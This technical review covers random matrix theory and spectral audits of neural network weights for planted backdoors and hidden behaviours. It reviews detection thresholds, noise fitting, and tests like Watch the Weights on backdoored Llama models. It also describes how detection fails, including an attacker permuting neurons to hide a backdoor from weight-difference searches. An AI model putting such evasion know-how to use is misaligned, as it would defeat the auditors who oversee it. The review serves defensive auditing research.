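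When the step size was somewhat too large, the runs again shared a leading direction, but it closely matched the main directions of variation in the photographs and had little to do with age. An outlier that recurs across training runs may therefore reflect a property of the data. A network with three hidden layers gave similar results, though the analysis covers only its first layer. The analysis also leaves out Adam, the adaptive optimiser used to train many current models, which rescales each weight's updates separately.

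### Features that emerge and sink back

In the linear model with unlimited data, a visible feature stays visible. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) shows that a feature can stop being visible when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others and the training labels are noisy. The paper studies gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, for a teacher θvvᵀ.

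In an input direction where the data have singular value x, the initial weights have shrunk to e^(−x²t) of their original size by time t, and the student has learned a share 1 − e^(−x²t) of the teacher's weights. The student has also fitted the label noise, which adds noise of relative size (1 − e^(−x²t))/x to its weights. It learns weak directions, where x is small, more slowly and ends up with more noise in them.

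Suppose that x is 1 for half the directions and 0.1 for the other half. At t = 3, the student has learned 95% of the teacher in the strong directions and 3% in the weak ones. It reaches 95% in the weak directions at t = 300, when the fitted noise there is almost ten times as large as in the strong directions. This late noise widens the bulk, which can then cover an outlier that had already emerged.

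The critical strength therefore falls and later rises again. With as many samples as dimensions, its lowest value is 1.69, and the equations of Coeurdoux and colleagues put it at about 6.6 once training has run to the end. The fate of a feature depends on its strength:

- Below 1.69, no outlier ever appears.
- Between 1.69 and about 6.6, an outlier appears and later sinks back into the bulk.
- Above about 6.6, the outlier appears and stays.

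In simulations with 500 by 500 matrices, a feature of strength 6 did become visible and then disappear again. Coeurdoux and colleagues conjecture that only these three outcomes are possible, and they support this with numerical results and a proof for nearly even inputs. The exact values apply to the sum of the weight matrix and its transpose, which they chose because it is easier to analyse than the weight matrix's singular values.

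The feature is still in the weights after the outlier sinks back into the noise. Its term θvvᵀ is still approaching full strength, but the noise has grown enough to hide it. An auditor who receives only the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) could therefore miss a feature that the same search would have found in an earlier one. The overlap was highest partway through the visible period, so a developer who wants an audit to succeed should keep intermediate checkpoints and let the auditor search all of them.

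An auditor with only the final matrix can undo part of the damage by multiplying it by the square root of the input covariance, which ordinary activations reveal. This equalises the noise. In the example, the formulas for uneven noise give the following thresholds for an SVD of the finished matrix:

| Where the feature's input direction lies | Plain SVD | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Strong input directions | 13.0 | 1.0 |
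| Weak input directions | 8.4 | 10.0 |

Rescaling makes features that read common input directions much easier to find and other features slightly harder to find. A feature that detects a backdoor trigger rarely seen in ordinary text is probably one of those that become harder to find.

The effect also occurs outside the solvable case. Coeurdoux and colleagues simulated inputs whose variances followed a power law. A feature of strength 10 stayed visible, features of strength 2 and 3 were visible only temporarily, and those of strength 1 or less never appeared. In a two-layer nonlinear network, outliers aligned with the teacher appeared in both layers at the same time and later disappeared from both. In a small attention model (attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens), only the value matrix, which enters the output linearly, showed this pattern. The key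 matrix had outliers at right angles to the teacher, so a search there would have found clear outliers unrelated to the feature.

### Escape in deep networks

For deep networks, Lauditi and colleagues account for how the learned directions depend on the initial weights with two linked calculations. The first tracks how the learned directions correlate across training steps and how strongly they respond to the initial noise. The second applies the trained matrix repeatedly to a test vector and uses the first calculation's results to find any outlier, a direction that the matrix amplifies more than those in the bulk. The "BBP time" is the first training step at which an outlier exists.

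In this theory, the bulk does not shrink. The network has a small, fixed number of outputs, so each update has low rank and leaves most of the initial noise unchanged. In the model of Park and colleagues, by contrast, the layer has as many outputs as rows, and the gradient acts on the entire matrix. If the bulk did not shrink, the feature of strength 1 in the 4096 by 4096 example would stay hidden however long training lasted.

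Each learned term is proportional to the learning rate and to an output multiplier, which controls how far training moves the hidden features. Lauditi and colleagues found that a larger multiplier produced larger outliers after the same number of steps. Their direct evidence on the learning rate comes from a different matrix, the neural tangent kernel, which describes how an update on one training example changes the network's outputs on the others. Its largest eigenvalue grew faster at a higher learning rate, until training reached the limit of stability.

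The effect of width depends on how the developer scales the network. Under μP, which adjusts the initial weights and learning rates so that features change by similar amounts at every width, outliers escaped at nearly the same time in narrow and wide networks. Under the older NTK scaling, features move less in wider networks, and escape time depended strongly on width. An auditor of a large model trained with μP might therefore be able to estimate when features become visible in it by planting them in a smaller version, but this estimate would be misleading under NTK scaling.

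Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, fitted the theory well. A few outliers left an otherwise stable bulk over thousands of steps, and networks of width 256 behaved much like those of width 2,048. Tasks with many possible outputs did not fit. In an ImageNet classifier and in language models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, training reshaped the whole bulk, so there is no fixed edge for a feature to cross and the time of escape is hard to define. Lauditi and colleagues offer a simplified model of this case, but it covers only one training step.

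### The argument that the threshold rarely matters

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, argues that the threshold has no practical importance in the setting he studies. He stacks ten successive updates to all of a model's parameters as the rows of a matrix with about 160 million columns. He then compares the singular values of this matrix with the critical strength ν(p(W − 1))^(1/4), where ν is the noise per entry, p the number of columns and W the number of rows. This is the usual s(nm)^(1/4) with one subtracted from the number of rows.

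Xu writes that even the smallest singular value is at least 20 times the threshold, but his measured minimums are 8 times for a small model trained on children's stories and 22.9 times for GPT-2, with medians of 53 and 56. He concludes that all ten directions are signal and that the important events in training happen when the gap between strong and weak signals opens or closes.

This argument is partly right. A matrix with ten rows and 160 million columns has an aspect ratio near zero, so noise alone gives it ten almost identical singular values. A hidden direction only about 1/64 as strong as those values is enough to produce a visible outlier.

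But the measured ratios do not show that all ten directions are signal. The critical strength applies to the hidden feature, whereas Xu compares it with observed singular values, which include noise. Pure noise in his matrix would have singular values of about ν√p, which is (p/(W − 1))^(1/4), or about 65, times the threshold, so a ratio of 50 or 60 is not evidence of signal. The gaps between neighbouring singular values are better evidence. The largest ratio between neighbours averaged 1.73 for GPT-2 and 2.17 for the smaller model, while independent noise would give almost exactly 1, so at least the leading directions are probably real.

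Whether Xu's result applies to an audit depends on the shape of the matrix. It does not apply to a single 4096 by 4096 weight matrix, because the bulk is wide and the threshold is half the bulk edge. Xu notes that the threshold can matter again in layer-by-layer analysis, with much longer windows, or when training is very noisy.

Access to the updates does not remove the threshold either. Suppose that ten updates to a 4096 by 4096 matrix each contain the same rank-one term of strength d, along with independent noise of standard deviation ν per entry. Writing the updates as ten long rows of a single matrix reveals the term when d exceeds about 36ν. Adding the updates together and running an ordinary SVD on the sum reveals it at about 20ν. The first method has the advantage of detecting a repeated change of any rank, but the auditor needs training records, which seldom come with a published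 model.

### Learning a feature and seeing it

Whether training can learn a feature depends on the data, but an SVD can find that feature only if it is strong enough relative to the noise in the weights. Both can involve the same kind of transition, so the two thresholds are easy to confuse. *Overparametrization bends the landscape* analyses a simple learning problem before training starts, using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves as the weights change. With enough training data, an outlier eigenvector of this matrix points towards the teacher's hidden signal. Adding parameters to the network shifts the amount of data required. This threshold is measured in training examples and does not determine how strong a spike must be to stand out in the finished weights.

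In the linear model, a layer can learn a feature long before the feature becomes visible. In the 4096 by 4096 example, the output for an input aligned with v already exceeds the noise along u by five standard deviations at step 10, but the outlier does not appear until step 82. During the 72 steps in between, the feature clearly affects the layer's output without changing the largest singular value.

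More data can make a feature easier to see. In the model of Coeurdoux and colleagues, input directions that the training data do not cover keep their initial noise forever. When the number of samples falls from one per dimension to one per hundred dimensions, the lowest critical strength reached during training rises from 1.69 to about 41. Noise can therefore hide a feature learned from little data, even though more training data, including data unrelated to the feature, would have removed that noise.

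Xu trained small transformers to process sequences of brackets. The models showed "grokking", a sudden jump from poor to nearly perfect performance on new examples. When test accuracy first passed 95%, the two largest singular values of one attention matrix differed by only 9% to 19%. By the end of training, the largest was between 1,756 and 3,187 times the second, mainly because weight decay had shrunk the second almost to zero. Two nearly equal singular values could both be outliers, so these figures do not show when a feature crossed the detectability threshold. But a search for one dominant direction at 95% accuracy would have found nothing remarkable, even though the models could already do the task.

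## What the spectra of trained networks show

The detection theory assumes a bulk with a clear edge and outliers beyond it. Martin and Mahoney looked for this pattern in trained networks and found it mainly in small ones. In LeNet5, a digit recogniser from the 1990s, the squared singular values of a 2,450 by 500 weight matrix fill a Marchenko–Pastur band up to about 3.5, with a few just above the edge and clear outliers reaching about 25. In AlexNet, a much larger image classifier from 2012, the spectrum of the first fully connected layer fades into a long tail with no visible edge. For the second fully connected layer, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, no choice of noise variance gave a good Marchenko–Pastur fit.

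Martin and Mahoney sorted such spectra into five main phases, plus a sixth for layers that training has constrained too heavily.

| Phase | Singular values |
|---|---|
| Random-like | Marchenko–Pastur band, no outliers |
| Bleeding-out | Band with extra values just above the edge |
| Bulk plus spikes | Band with clear outliers |
| Bulk decay | Band that fades into a tail |
| Heavy-tailed | Long tail, no usable edge |
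| Rank collapse | Many values at zero |

The phase depends partly on training choices. When Martin and Mahoney lowered the batch size (the number of examples per update) from 500 to 2, one layer of a small AlexNet passed through all five main phases, and the network's accuracy on new images rose. They also warn that a matrix can have a random-like spectrum without being random.

Nearly every large model that Martin and Mahoney examined had heavy-tailed spectra. The upper part of the spectrum roughly followed a power law, in which the density of squared singular values λ falls as λ^(−α), and α was between 2 and 4 in more than 80% of layers. In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) tested eight spectra and rejected a power law for six, including that of AlexNet's second fully connected layer, to which Martin and Mahoney had fitted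 α = 2.25. A power law can be the best of several candidate curves and still fit poorly. For an auditor, the exact curve matters less than the absence of a clear upper edge to the bulk of the spectrum.

### Most singular values still behave like noise

The main result of Thamm and colleagues was that most of the spectrum of a trained image classifier still has the statistics of a random matrix. Their first test used the gaps between neighbouring singular values. In a random matrix the singular values repel each other, so very small gaps are rare. Once the spectrum has been rescaled to make the average gap 1 everywhere, a gap of size s has density

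(πs/2)·exp(−πs²/4).

The rescaling removes the effect of the bulk's shape, so the test works even where the Marchenko–Pastur law does not fit. The gaps in AlexNet's fully connected layers agreed with the formula, although the full spectra of those layers look heavy-tailed.

The second test used the singular vectors. In a random matrix, the m entries of a singular vector follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1/√m. In most of the layers tested, only the vectors with the largest singular values clearly departed from this distribution.

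A layer can pass both tests and still have learned something. Thamm and colleagues trained one network in a "lazy" regime, where a rescaled output lets the network learn while its weights barely change. It reached 50.4% accuracy on new images, against 55.2% for an ordinary network, and the spectrum of its second hidden layer was almost exactly that of its random starting weights. When they put the starting weights back into that layer, accuracy fell to 42.3%, so the layer had learned something that its spectrum did not show. They also point out that if a student network perfectly copied a random teacher, its weights would all be learned but indistinguishable from noise.

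In a companion study, *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022) set singular values to zero, starting with the smallest, to find which ones the network needs. In one layer of a small image classifier, they could remove about 90% of them before training accuracy dropped sharply. After training on random labels, which a network can only memorise, they could remove only about 30%. The network had stored the memorised labels in intermediate singular values, whose vectors still passed the test for randomness. A backdoor is also an exception to the general rule that a network learns, so it might be stored in the same part of the spectrum, but the study did not test this.

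### The small singular values of transformers

The smallest singular values did not matter in those image classifiers, but Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, found that they did in three transformer language models: BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. Each block in these models has query and key matrices, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and a value matrix, which determines what it receives. An attention-output matrix writes the result to the residual stream. The feed-forward part has an up-projection, a down-projection and, in Llama, a gate-projection.

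The table shows where singular values left the Marchenko–Pastur band in the tenth block of two of the models.

| Matrix | Pythia-410M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Above the band | Above the band |
| Key and value | Above | Above and below |
| Attention-output | Inside | Inside |
| Up-projection | Above and below | Above and below |
| Gate-projection | Not present | Above and below |
| Down-projection | Above and below | None below |

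BERT's up-projection also had outliers at both ends. In all three models, the query matrices deviated more from the band than the attention-output matrices when averaged over all blocks.

To test whether the outliers were related to the data, Staats and colleagues recorded the activations entering each matrix and computed their main directions of variation. For each input singular vector, they then took the largest cosine with any of these directions. In BERT's up-projection, which has 768 input dimensions, this cosine exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and was much lower inside the band. For an unrelated vector, the largest of the 768 cosines would be about 0.13. Squaring the cosines gives overlaps of more than 0.25 and about 0.02. Attention-output matrices showed almost no alignment in the tenth block, but in Pythia's fifteenth block, the singular vectors with the largest singular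 values did align with the activation directions.

After 1,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training updates, the singular vectors with the largest singular values were already aligned with the activations in every matrix type. In the feed-forward matrices, the singular vectors with the smallest singular values aligned only late in training.

Staats and colleagues next divided each matrix's singular values into tenths by size and set one tenth to zero in all Pythia matrices of one type. They then measured perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity the most. In the up- and down-projections, however, removing the smallest tenth raised it more than removing an intermediate tenth. In a noise matrix of this shape, four times as long as it is wide, the smallest tenth contributes only about 3% of the sum of the squared singular values.

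In the last experiment, Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the variation between five training runs, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. They conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through these small singular values. They also warn, without having tested it, that compressing a model after safety training could undo that training.

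The BERT comparison shows that the fine-tuned model depends on the removed directions, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning stored anything in them. In the first case, the model was fine-tuned after the removal, which could have repaired the damage, while in the second, no training followed the removal.

In another experiment in the same paper, Staats and colleagues trained two image classifiers, one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. They then removed singular values from the first two layers of each network until 80% of their sum was gone. The fully trained network still reached 50% accuracy, but the one with frozen layers fell to random guessing because its later layers had adapted to the random weights and could not work without them. A removal test therefore identifies directions that a network uses, including some that it never learned.

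### What an audit of the largest singular values misses

The spiked model cannot explain an outlier below the bulk. Below the lower edge the product φ(z)ψ(z) is negative, so the condition φ(z)ψ(z) = 1/θ² has no solution for any spike unrelated to the noise. A simple explanation is that training changed weights that were already there. Suppose it multiplies the matrix's output along one direction u, on the shorter side, by a factor g below 1:

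W = X − (1 − g)uuᵀX.

The variance along u falls from 1 to g², and the theory of sample covariance matrices predicts an outlier below the bulk if g² < 1 − √c.

For a 768 by 3072 matrix, c is 0.25 and the outlier appears once g is below 0.71. At g = 0.5, the smallest singular value falls from 0.50 to 0.41. The change is rank-one with strength 0.5, whereas an independent spike would need a strength of 0.71 to become visible at the top of the spectrum. In a square matrix, 1 − √c is zero, so no such outlier can appear. This agrees with the table, where every matrix with outliers below the band is rectangular.

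An auditor who lists only the strongest singular directions of this matrix would not find the change, because it ranks last of 768. A full SVD includes it, so checking the lower edge of every rectangular matrix takes little extra computation. Faster algorithms that compute only the leading directions would leave it out.

This does not mean that a backdoor is likely to be among the smallest singular values. The BERT result comes from one small model and one harmless task, and the smallest tenth of the singular values in each feed-forward matrix covers about 77 directions. The result also concerns the complete weights, not the weight difference. In the example, uuᵀX is the weakest direction of W, but it would be the strongest direction of the weight difference if nothing else had changed.

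### What the noise consists of

The noise X in W = X + P can come from at least three sources in a trained network, and not all of them behave like independent random numbers.

The random starting values left in trained weights are the kind of noise that best fits the theory. In the image classifiers that Thamm and colleagues studied, the bulk of the spectrum was nearly the same after training as before. Large language models, however, usually train with weight decay, which gradually shrinks the starting values. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, for example, each update shrinks the old weights by 0.003%, so only about 5% of each starting value remains after 100,000 updates. If such a model still has a Marchenko–Pastur bulk, most of that bulk must have formed during training.

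Part of it could be optimiser noise. Each update uses a random batch of examples, so the weights move partly at random. *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) cites, as background, work by physicists who modelled the resulting motion of the singular values as Dyson Brownian motion, in which the values wander randomly and repel each other. But each update is built from activations and error signals, so its random part is probably larger in some rows and columns than in others, and uneven noise moves the threshold.

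The third source is interference between features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe it in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic's interpretability team that they call very preliminary. Their first model compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructs them. Ideally each feature would connect only to itself, but because the features are in superposition, the trained model also has unwanted connections between different features, which they call interference weights.

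When Olah and colleagues retrained the model from another random start, the useful connections appeared both times, but the interference weights were unrelated between the two runs. In a second model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interfering connections overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. Their more principled test removes one connection at a time and checks whether the model's loss gets worse.

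Both ways of identifying interference could mistake a backdoor for interference. If an attacker had poisoned only one of two training runs, the backdoor's connections would differ between the models, as interference does. Removing one of these connections would not increase the loss on data without the trigger. Olah and colleagues think analyses for alignment can probably ignore interference weights, but they say this claim needs serious scrutiny.

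Interference weights connect features, so they are not the entries of X, but they show that some of the apparent noise comes from the features' geometry. The threshold formula requires noise that is independent of the hidden directions, and an auditor cannot assume that this part is.

### Fitting the noise level

An auditor normally has to estimate the standard deviation of the noise from the matrix under test, and even a small error moves the estimated bulk edge enough to matter. The table shows the effect for a 4096 by 4096 matrix with independent noise, in normalised units, assuming the auditor counts every singular value above the estimated edge as an outlier.

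| Error in the noise estimate | Estimated edge | Noise values counted as features | Weakest spike that exceeds the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% too low | 1.90 | About 55 | – |
| 1% too low | 1.98 | About 5 | – |
| None | 2.00 | About 0 | 1.00 |
| 1% too high | 2.02 | 0 | 1.15 |
| 5% too high | 2.10 | 0 | 1.37 |
| 12% too high | 2.24 | 0 | 1.62 |

The case in the last row could easily occur. If strong features account for 20% of the sum of a matrix's squared entries and the auditor uses the variance of all the entries as the noise variance, the estimated noise standard deviation is 12% too high. Strong features then hide weaker ones, even if their directions are unrelated. Staats and colleagues calculated their bands for Pythia and Llama from each matrix's own variance, because weight decay had shrunk some of Llama's matrices so much that the variance at initialization no longer applied.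 Some values they place inside the band might therefore fall outside a narrower one.

Using the median singular value reduces this error because a few large outliers barely affect the median. For a square noise matrix, the median is 0.81 in normalised units, so dividing the observed median by 0.81 gives the noise level. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix, 40 outliers would make this estimate about 1% too high. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) estimates the noise from the median squared singular value and calls the resulting threshold approximate because trained weights may be heavy-tailed.

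Fitting the band by eye requires judgement. Martin and Mahoney show two fits to the same layer of their small AlexNet. One places the edge where the bulk visibly ends and leaves 9 outliers, but it predicts more values just below the edge than the layer has. The other matches the density there and leaves 18 values above its edge. They prefer the second fit if the bulk follows the Marchenko–Pastur law, but they note that choosing between the fits is hard with a single trained network and that the best way to automate the choice is an open problem.

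Thamm and colleagues made the fit more flexible by setting the lower end of the band at the smallest observed singular value and fitting the upper end and the variance separately. This describes the bulk of a trained network's spectrum better, but the upper end can extend far enough to include weak outliers, which makes the band less suitable for detecting them.

### Outliers that survive shuffling

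Another way to estimate the noise is to move every entry of the matrix to a random position. This keeps the values but destroys any pattern across rows and columns, so a feature spread over many entries disappears. The shuffled matrix should then have a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum without outliers.

The spectrum of a shuffled weight matrix sometimes has outliers, which Martin and Hinrichs (2025) proposed calling "correlation traps" in *SETOL*. To study when these traps form, Prakash and Martin trained three small networks far beyond the point of grokking, until accuracy on new examples fell again while training accuracy stayed high. The shuffled layers had almost no traps before this decline and many during it. One digit classifier, whose test accuracy had dropped to 50%, had an average of 38 traps across its three layers.

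Prakash and Martin interpret traps as possible signs of overfitting. Traps could also cause false alarms for an auditor searching for features, because they show that a matrix can have outliers without any pattern across its rows and columns.

The likely cause is a small number of extreme weights. A single large entry is a spike, and it remains one after shuffling. In the classifier's 200 by 784 first layer, such an entry produces an outlier once it exceeds about 20 standard deviations of the noise, compared with 64 in a 4096 by 4096 matrix.

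Prakash and Martin argue that traps are more complicated than this. Subtracting each layer's mean left 36 of the 38 traps, which rules out an offset shared by all entries. Zeroing the largest weights, one for each trap, still left 23. But removing the largest weights also lowers the noise level, so the next largest can become outliers. In another control, they filled each matrix with values drawn at random, with replacement, from the layer's own weights. The trap counts were almost identical, so the distribution of individual weights is enough to produce the traps.

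A trap can still affect the model's behaviour. Prakash and Martin removed traps one at a time, undid the shuffle and tested the network. Some removals improved accuracy, some reduced it and some had no effect. When they continued training the digit classifier and removed traps during training, its test accuracy rose from 50% to 64%. It reached 51% with continued training alone and 59% when they edited the largest weights instead. They also found many traps in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight language models from OpenAI, but did not test whether those traps affect behaviour.

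An auditor should therefore examine extreme weights separately and cap them before the SVD, so that they cannot produce outliers that hide broader features.

### Thresholds without a bulk edge

Heavy tails undermine a single threshold in different ways depending on their source. If the individual weights are heavy-tailed, noise alone produces outliers. For example, if the noise entries are independent and the fraction larger than x in magnitude falls as 1/x³, about 12 entries in a 4096 by 4096 matrix would exceed 64 standard deviations, and each would produce its own outlier. A larger matrix would have more. For tails this heavy, Martin and Mahoney list no bulk edge.

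They think that the tails in trained networks come instead from correlations between weights. The tail would then consist largely of learned structure of every strength, with no cutoff in size that separates signal from noise. Martin and Hinrichs associate the best-trained layers with a power-law exponent α close to 2, which is a very heavy tail. If they are right, thresholds based on a bulk edge work worst in those layers. A feature in the middle of such a tail has a large singular value, but so do hundreds of others, and nothing in the spectrum distinguishes it.

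The tests used by Thamm and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they compare each part of the spectrum only with its immediate surroundings. They need neither a noise level nor an edge, but they have little power to detect a single feature. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the standard test of the gaps between neighbouring singular values rejects randomness only if their cumulative distribution differs from the random-matrix prediction by about 2%. That requires a change in about 90 gaps, and one feature noticeably changes only one or two. Gaps can also look random in a matrix that is mostly signal, because a small random component can make neighbouring singular values repel.

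The singular-vector test can examine one direction at a time, but Thamm and colleagues averaged its results over 15 neighbouring vectors, which would dilute the effect of a single unusual one. The test detects directions whose entries are not Gaussian, such as those concentrated on a few neurons. It would miss a direction spread over all neurons with Gaussian entries, however strong the feature.

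Simulation offers a more flexible null model. Prakash and Martin generated 1,000 Gaussian matrices of the same size as the real layer and applied the same shuffling and fitting to each. They measured how far each spectrum deviated from its best-fitting Marchenko–Pastur curve and ranked the real layer among the simulated ones. If b of B simulated matrices deviate at least as much as the real one, the p-value is (1 + b)/(B + 1).

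The simulation was necessary because the usual formula for this test assumes independent data, and singular values are not independent. It gave a probability above 0.99 for all 1,000 pure-noise matrices, so it would almost never have flagged a matrix. With the simulated reference, the digit classifier's first layer had a probability of 0.11 early in training, 0.94 after it had learned to generalise and 0.001, the lowest possible value, after its accuracy had collapsed.

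An auditor could apply the same method to the largest singular value or any other statistic, and the result would include the error from fitting the noise level. Llama-3.1-8B has 224 attention and feed-forward matrices, so limiting the chance of any false alarm across all of them to 5% would take about 4,500 simulations per matrix.

The answer still depends on what the simulation preserves. Shuffling all the entries of a matrix evens out differences in noise between rows, so a matrix with uneven noise can fail the test without containing a feature. Shuffling within each row keeps those differences but evens out the ones between columns.

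## Tests on models with behaviours planted by researchers

Many fine-tuned models start from a public base model, so an auditor can subtract the base model's weights and search the difference, ΔW, without needing a null model of the whole trained matrix. Researchers have tried this on models in which they had planted a backdoor or another hidden behaviour, so they knew what the search should find.

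### What subtraction removes

ΔW contains the planted feature, everything else the model learned during fine-tuning, and the noise that fine-tuning added. Whatever fine-tuning left unchanged cancels out, including the base model's own features, the interference between them, and any random starting values that remain.

Looking for a new feature in ΔW, the change in the weights during fine-tuning, can make much weaker features detectable than looking in the full matrix, because the spectral threshold is proportional to the noise. Suppose the entries of a 4096 by 4096 matrix have standard deviation 0.02, and fine-tuning moves each of them at random by about 0.0002. In the full matrix, a new feature produces an outlier only if its strength is above 1.28, even if everything else behaves like ideal noise. In ΔW, the threshold is 0.0128.

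Zhong and Raghunathan give a reason to expect spikes in ΔW. If a layer receives the same activation v at every training step, each gradient update is a multiple of gvᵀ, where g is the error signal at the layer's output. Since only g changes between steps, the updates add up to a rank-one matrix whose input direction is v. Real training mixes many inputs, so a planted feature would have this form only approximately.

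Zhong and Raghunathan tested their detection method, "Watch the Weights", on five Llama 2 models that other researchers had backdoored by poisoning the feedback training. Using ΔW, the fine-tuned weights minus the initial weights, the method flagged at least 99% of triggered completions in every model. Using an SVD of the fine-tuned weights themselves, it flagged 100% in two models, 45% and 43% in two others, and 7% in the last. The false-alarm rate was about 10%, so for the last model the method did no better than random flagging. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that noise from the initial weights caused the difference.

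Subtraction also requires the neurons of the two models to be in the same order. An attacker can shuffle the hidden neurons of a feed-forward block, together with the matching rows and columns, without changing what the model computes. Each entry of ΔW is then the difference between two unrelated weights. In the example above, the noise would rise to 0.028 per entry and the threshold to 1.81, which is worse than not subtracting. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) found in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that this trick hid backdoors from weight-based methods. However, Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the unusually large ΔW would reveal the shuffle. An auditor could probably undo it by matching each neuron to its original.

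### A theorem about fine-tuning, without an experiment

In *The Spectral Geometry of Misalignment*, Gupta (2026) applies the theory of spikes directly to ΔW, modelling it as independent noise plus a few rank-one terms. Gupta states that a term is visible if and only if θ > √γ, where γ is the aspect ratio (c in this report). Here θ is a squared strength, β²/(pσ²), where β is the strength of the term, σ is the noise per entry and p is the longer side of the matrix. The condition is therefore the usual threshold, s(nm)^(1/4), written in the covariance convention.

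Gupta's main proposition is that a fine-tune's signal is harder to detect when it is spread over more directions. Let τ be the sum of the squared strengths θ. If r directions share τ equally, each has squared strength τ/r, so they produce outliers only if r < τ/√γ. With τ = 16, the signal is visible if it occupies at most 15 directions in a square matrix, or 26 in an 11008 by 4096 feed-forward matrix. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix, this signal's squared norm would be only 0.4% of the noise's.

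The proposition would help an auditor if harmful fine-tuning concentrated its changes in a few directions while harmless fine-tuning of the same size spread them over many. An outlier would then indicate a problem even if the auditor had no example of bad behaviour. Gupta ran no experiment and says this assumption is untested. Zhong and Raghunathan give some reason to doubt it, since they found that ordinary instruction tuning also produces leading directions with narrow topics, such as emoji or prompts for image generators. However, they did not compare fine-tunes of equal size, so their finding does not refute the assumption.

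The manuscript also understates the width of the uncertain range around the threshold. It gives the width as order n^(−2/3), or about 0.4% for n = 4096, when it should be order n^(−1/3), or about 6%. The error comes from treating the outlier's distance from the bulk edge as proportional to the excess strength.

Gupta restricts the detection claim to full fine-tuning, in which training can change every weight. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 gives a ΔW with at most 16 non-zero singular values and no bulk. All its directions are visible, and the auditor has to work out which ones matter. Much of the experimental evidence comes from adapters, so it cannot test the threshold.

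### Watch the Weights, step by step

The method of Zhong and Raghunathan has four steps:

1. Compute ΔW for the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, the attention-output matrix and the down-projection.
2. Take the SVD of each difference and keep the 20 output directions with the largest singular values, which gives 40 directions per layer.
3. Run the model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine with any token's activation.
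4. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside a recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

The false-alarm rate can be bounded without a model of the noise. After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next ordinary one has a 2/n chance of setting a new minimum or maximum for a given direction. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n, which is 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. The measured rate in the backdoor tests was below 1%, probably because an unusual conversation tends to fall outside the range for several directions at once.

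The table shows results for backdoors and for "unlearning", which is training meant to remove knowledge of a topic. For unlearned models, a hit means flagging a conversation about the removed topic.

| Models | Share of completions flagged |
|---|---|
| LoRA backdoors, four kinds of trigger | 100% |
| LoRA backdoor with several alternative triggers | 66.67% |
| Full fine-tunes, averages for three kinds of trigger | 93.33% to 100% |
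| Poisoned feedback, average of five models | 99.81% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 91.00% |
| Unlearning of hazardous biology and hacking | 36.21% |
| Unlearning of harmful content | 95.42% |

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 66.67% to two of the triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations and so had already widened the ranges. When they repeated the test on a second model with rare trigger words, the share of prompts flagged before the model answered rose from 27% to 53%, but the share of completions flagged rose only to 69.70%. Common words therefore explain only part of the weakness, although the second model's training differed in some details.

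These figures are for a monitor that checks inputs as they arrive, so an auditor learns nothing about the backdoor unless someone uses the trigger.

Zhong and Raghunathan chose the cutoff of 20 directions by trial rather than deriving it from a bulk edge. A search of the top ten would have missed the twelfth-ranked direction in their case study, and a search of the top 20 would miss a feature at rank 21 without any sign that it had been missed.

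### Topics that left no direction

Something like this may have happened when Zhong and Raghunathan audited three ordinary instruction-tuned models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each model on a million conversations and, for each direction, collected the conversations with the most extreme cosines. A language model then summarised ten conversations from each end in at most ten words. Some findings held up. Qwen had 26 directions whose summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama, and in a separate test it used emoji in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

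OLMo's training data are public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could compare topics with directions.

| Topic | Share of OLMo's fine-tuning data, two stages | Directions found |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 3.74% and 1.74% | 0 |
| Marketing | 5.77% and 3.71% | 2 |
| Mathematics | 7.74% and 4.84% | 15 |
| Prompts for the image generator Midjourney | 0.13% and 0.10% | 3 |

Politics was at least 17 times as common as Midjourney prompts in the training data, but the search found no recognisable direction for it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a topic does not necessarily change a model's behaviour. They note that OLMo solved only 8.5% of the problems in a standard mathematics test despite all its mathematical training data.

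A political direction might also have ranked below the top 20, or the summary might have dropped the topic. In one example from the paper, a direction in Llama had Chinese political essays at its extreme end, but the ten-word summary mentioned only "boundary words or fragments". The experiment therefore cannot show whether the zero for politics is a correct negative or a missed detection.

### Reading directions as words

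Petrowitsch and colleagues translated singular vectors into words, which removed the need for triggered traffic. A model's last step compares the residual stream with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, so an auditor can score any output direction against the same vectors and list the best matches. Because later layers may transform the direction before that step, the team's best method first multiplies it by a matrix that approximates the average effect of those layers on ordinary text.

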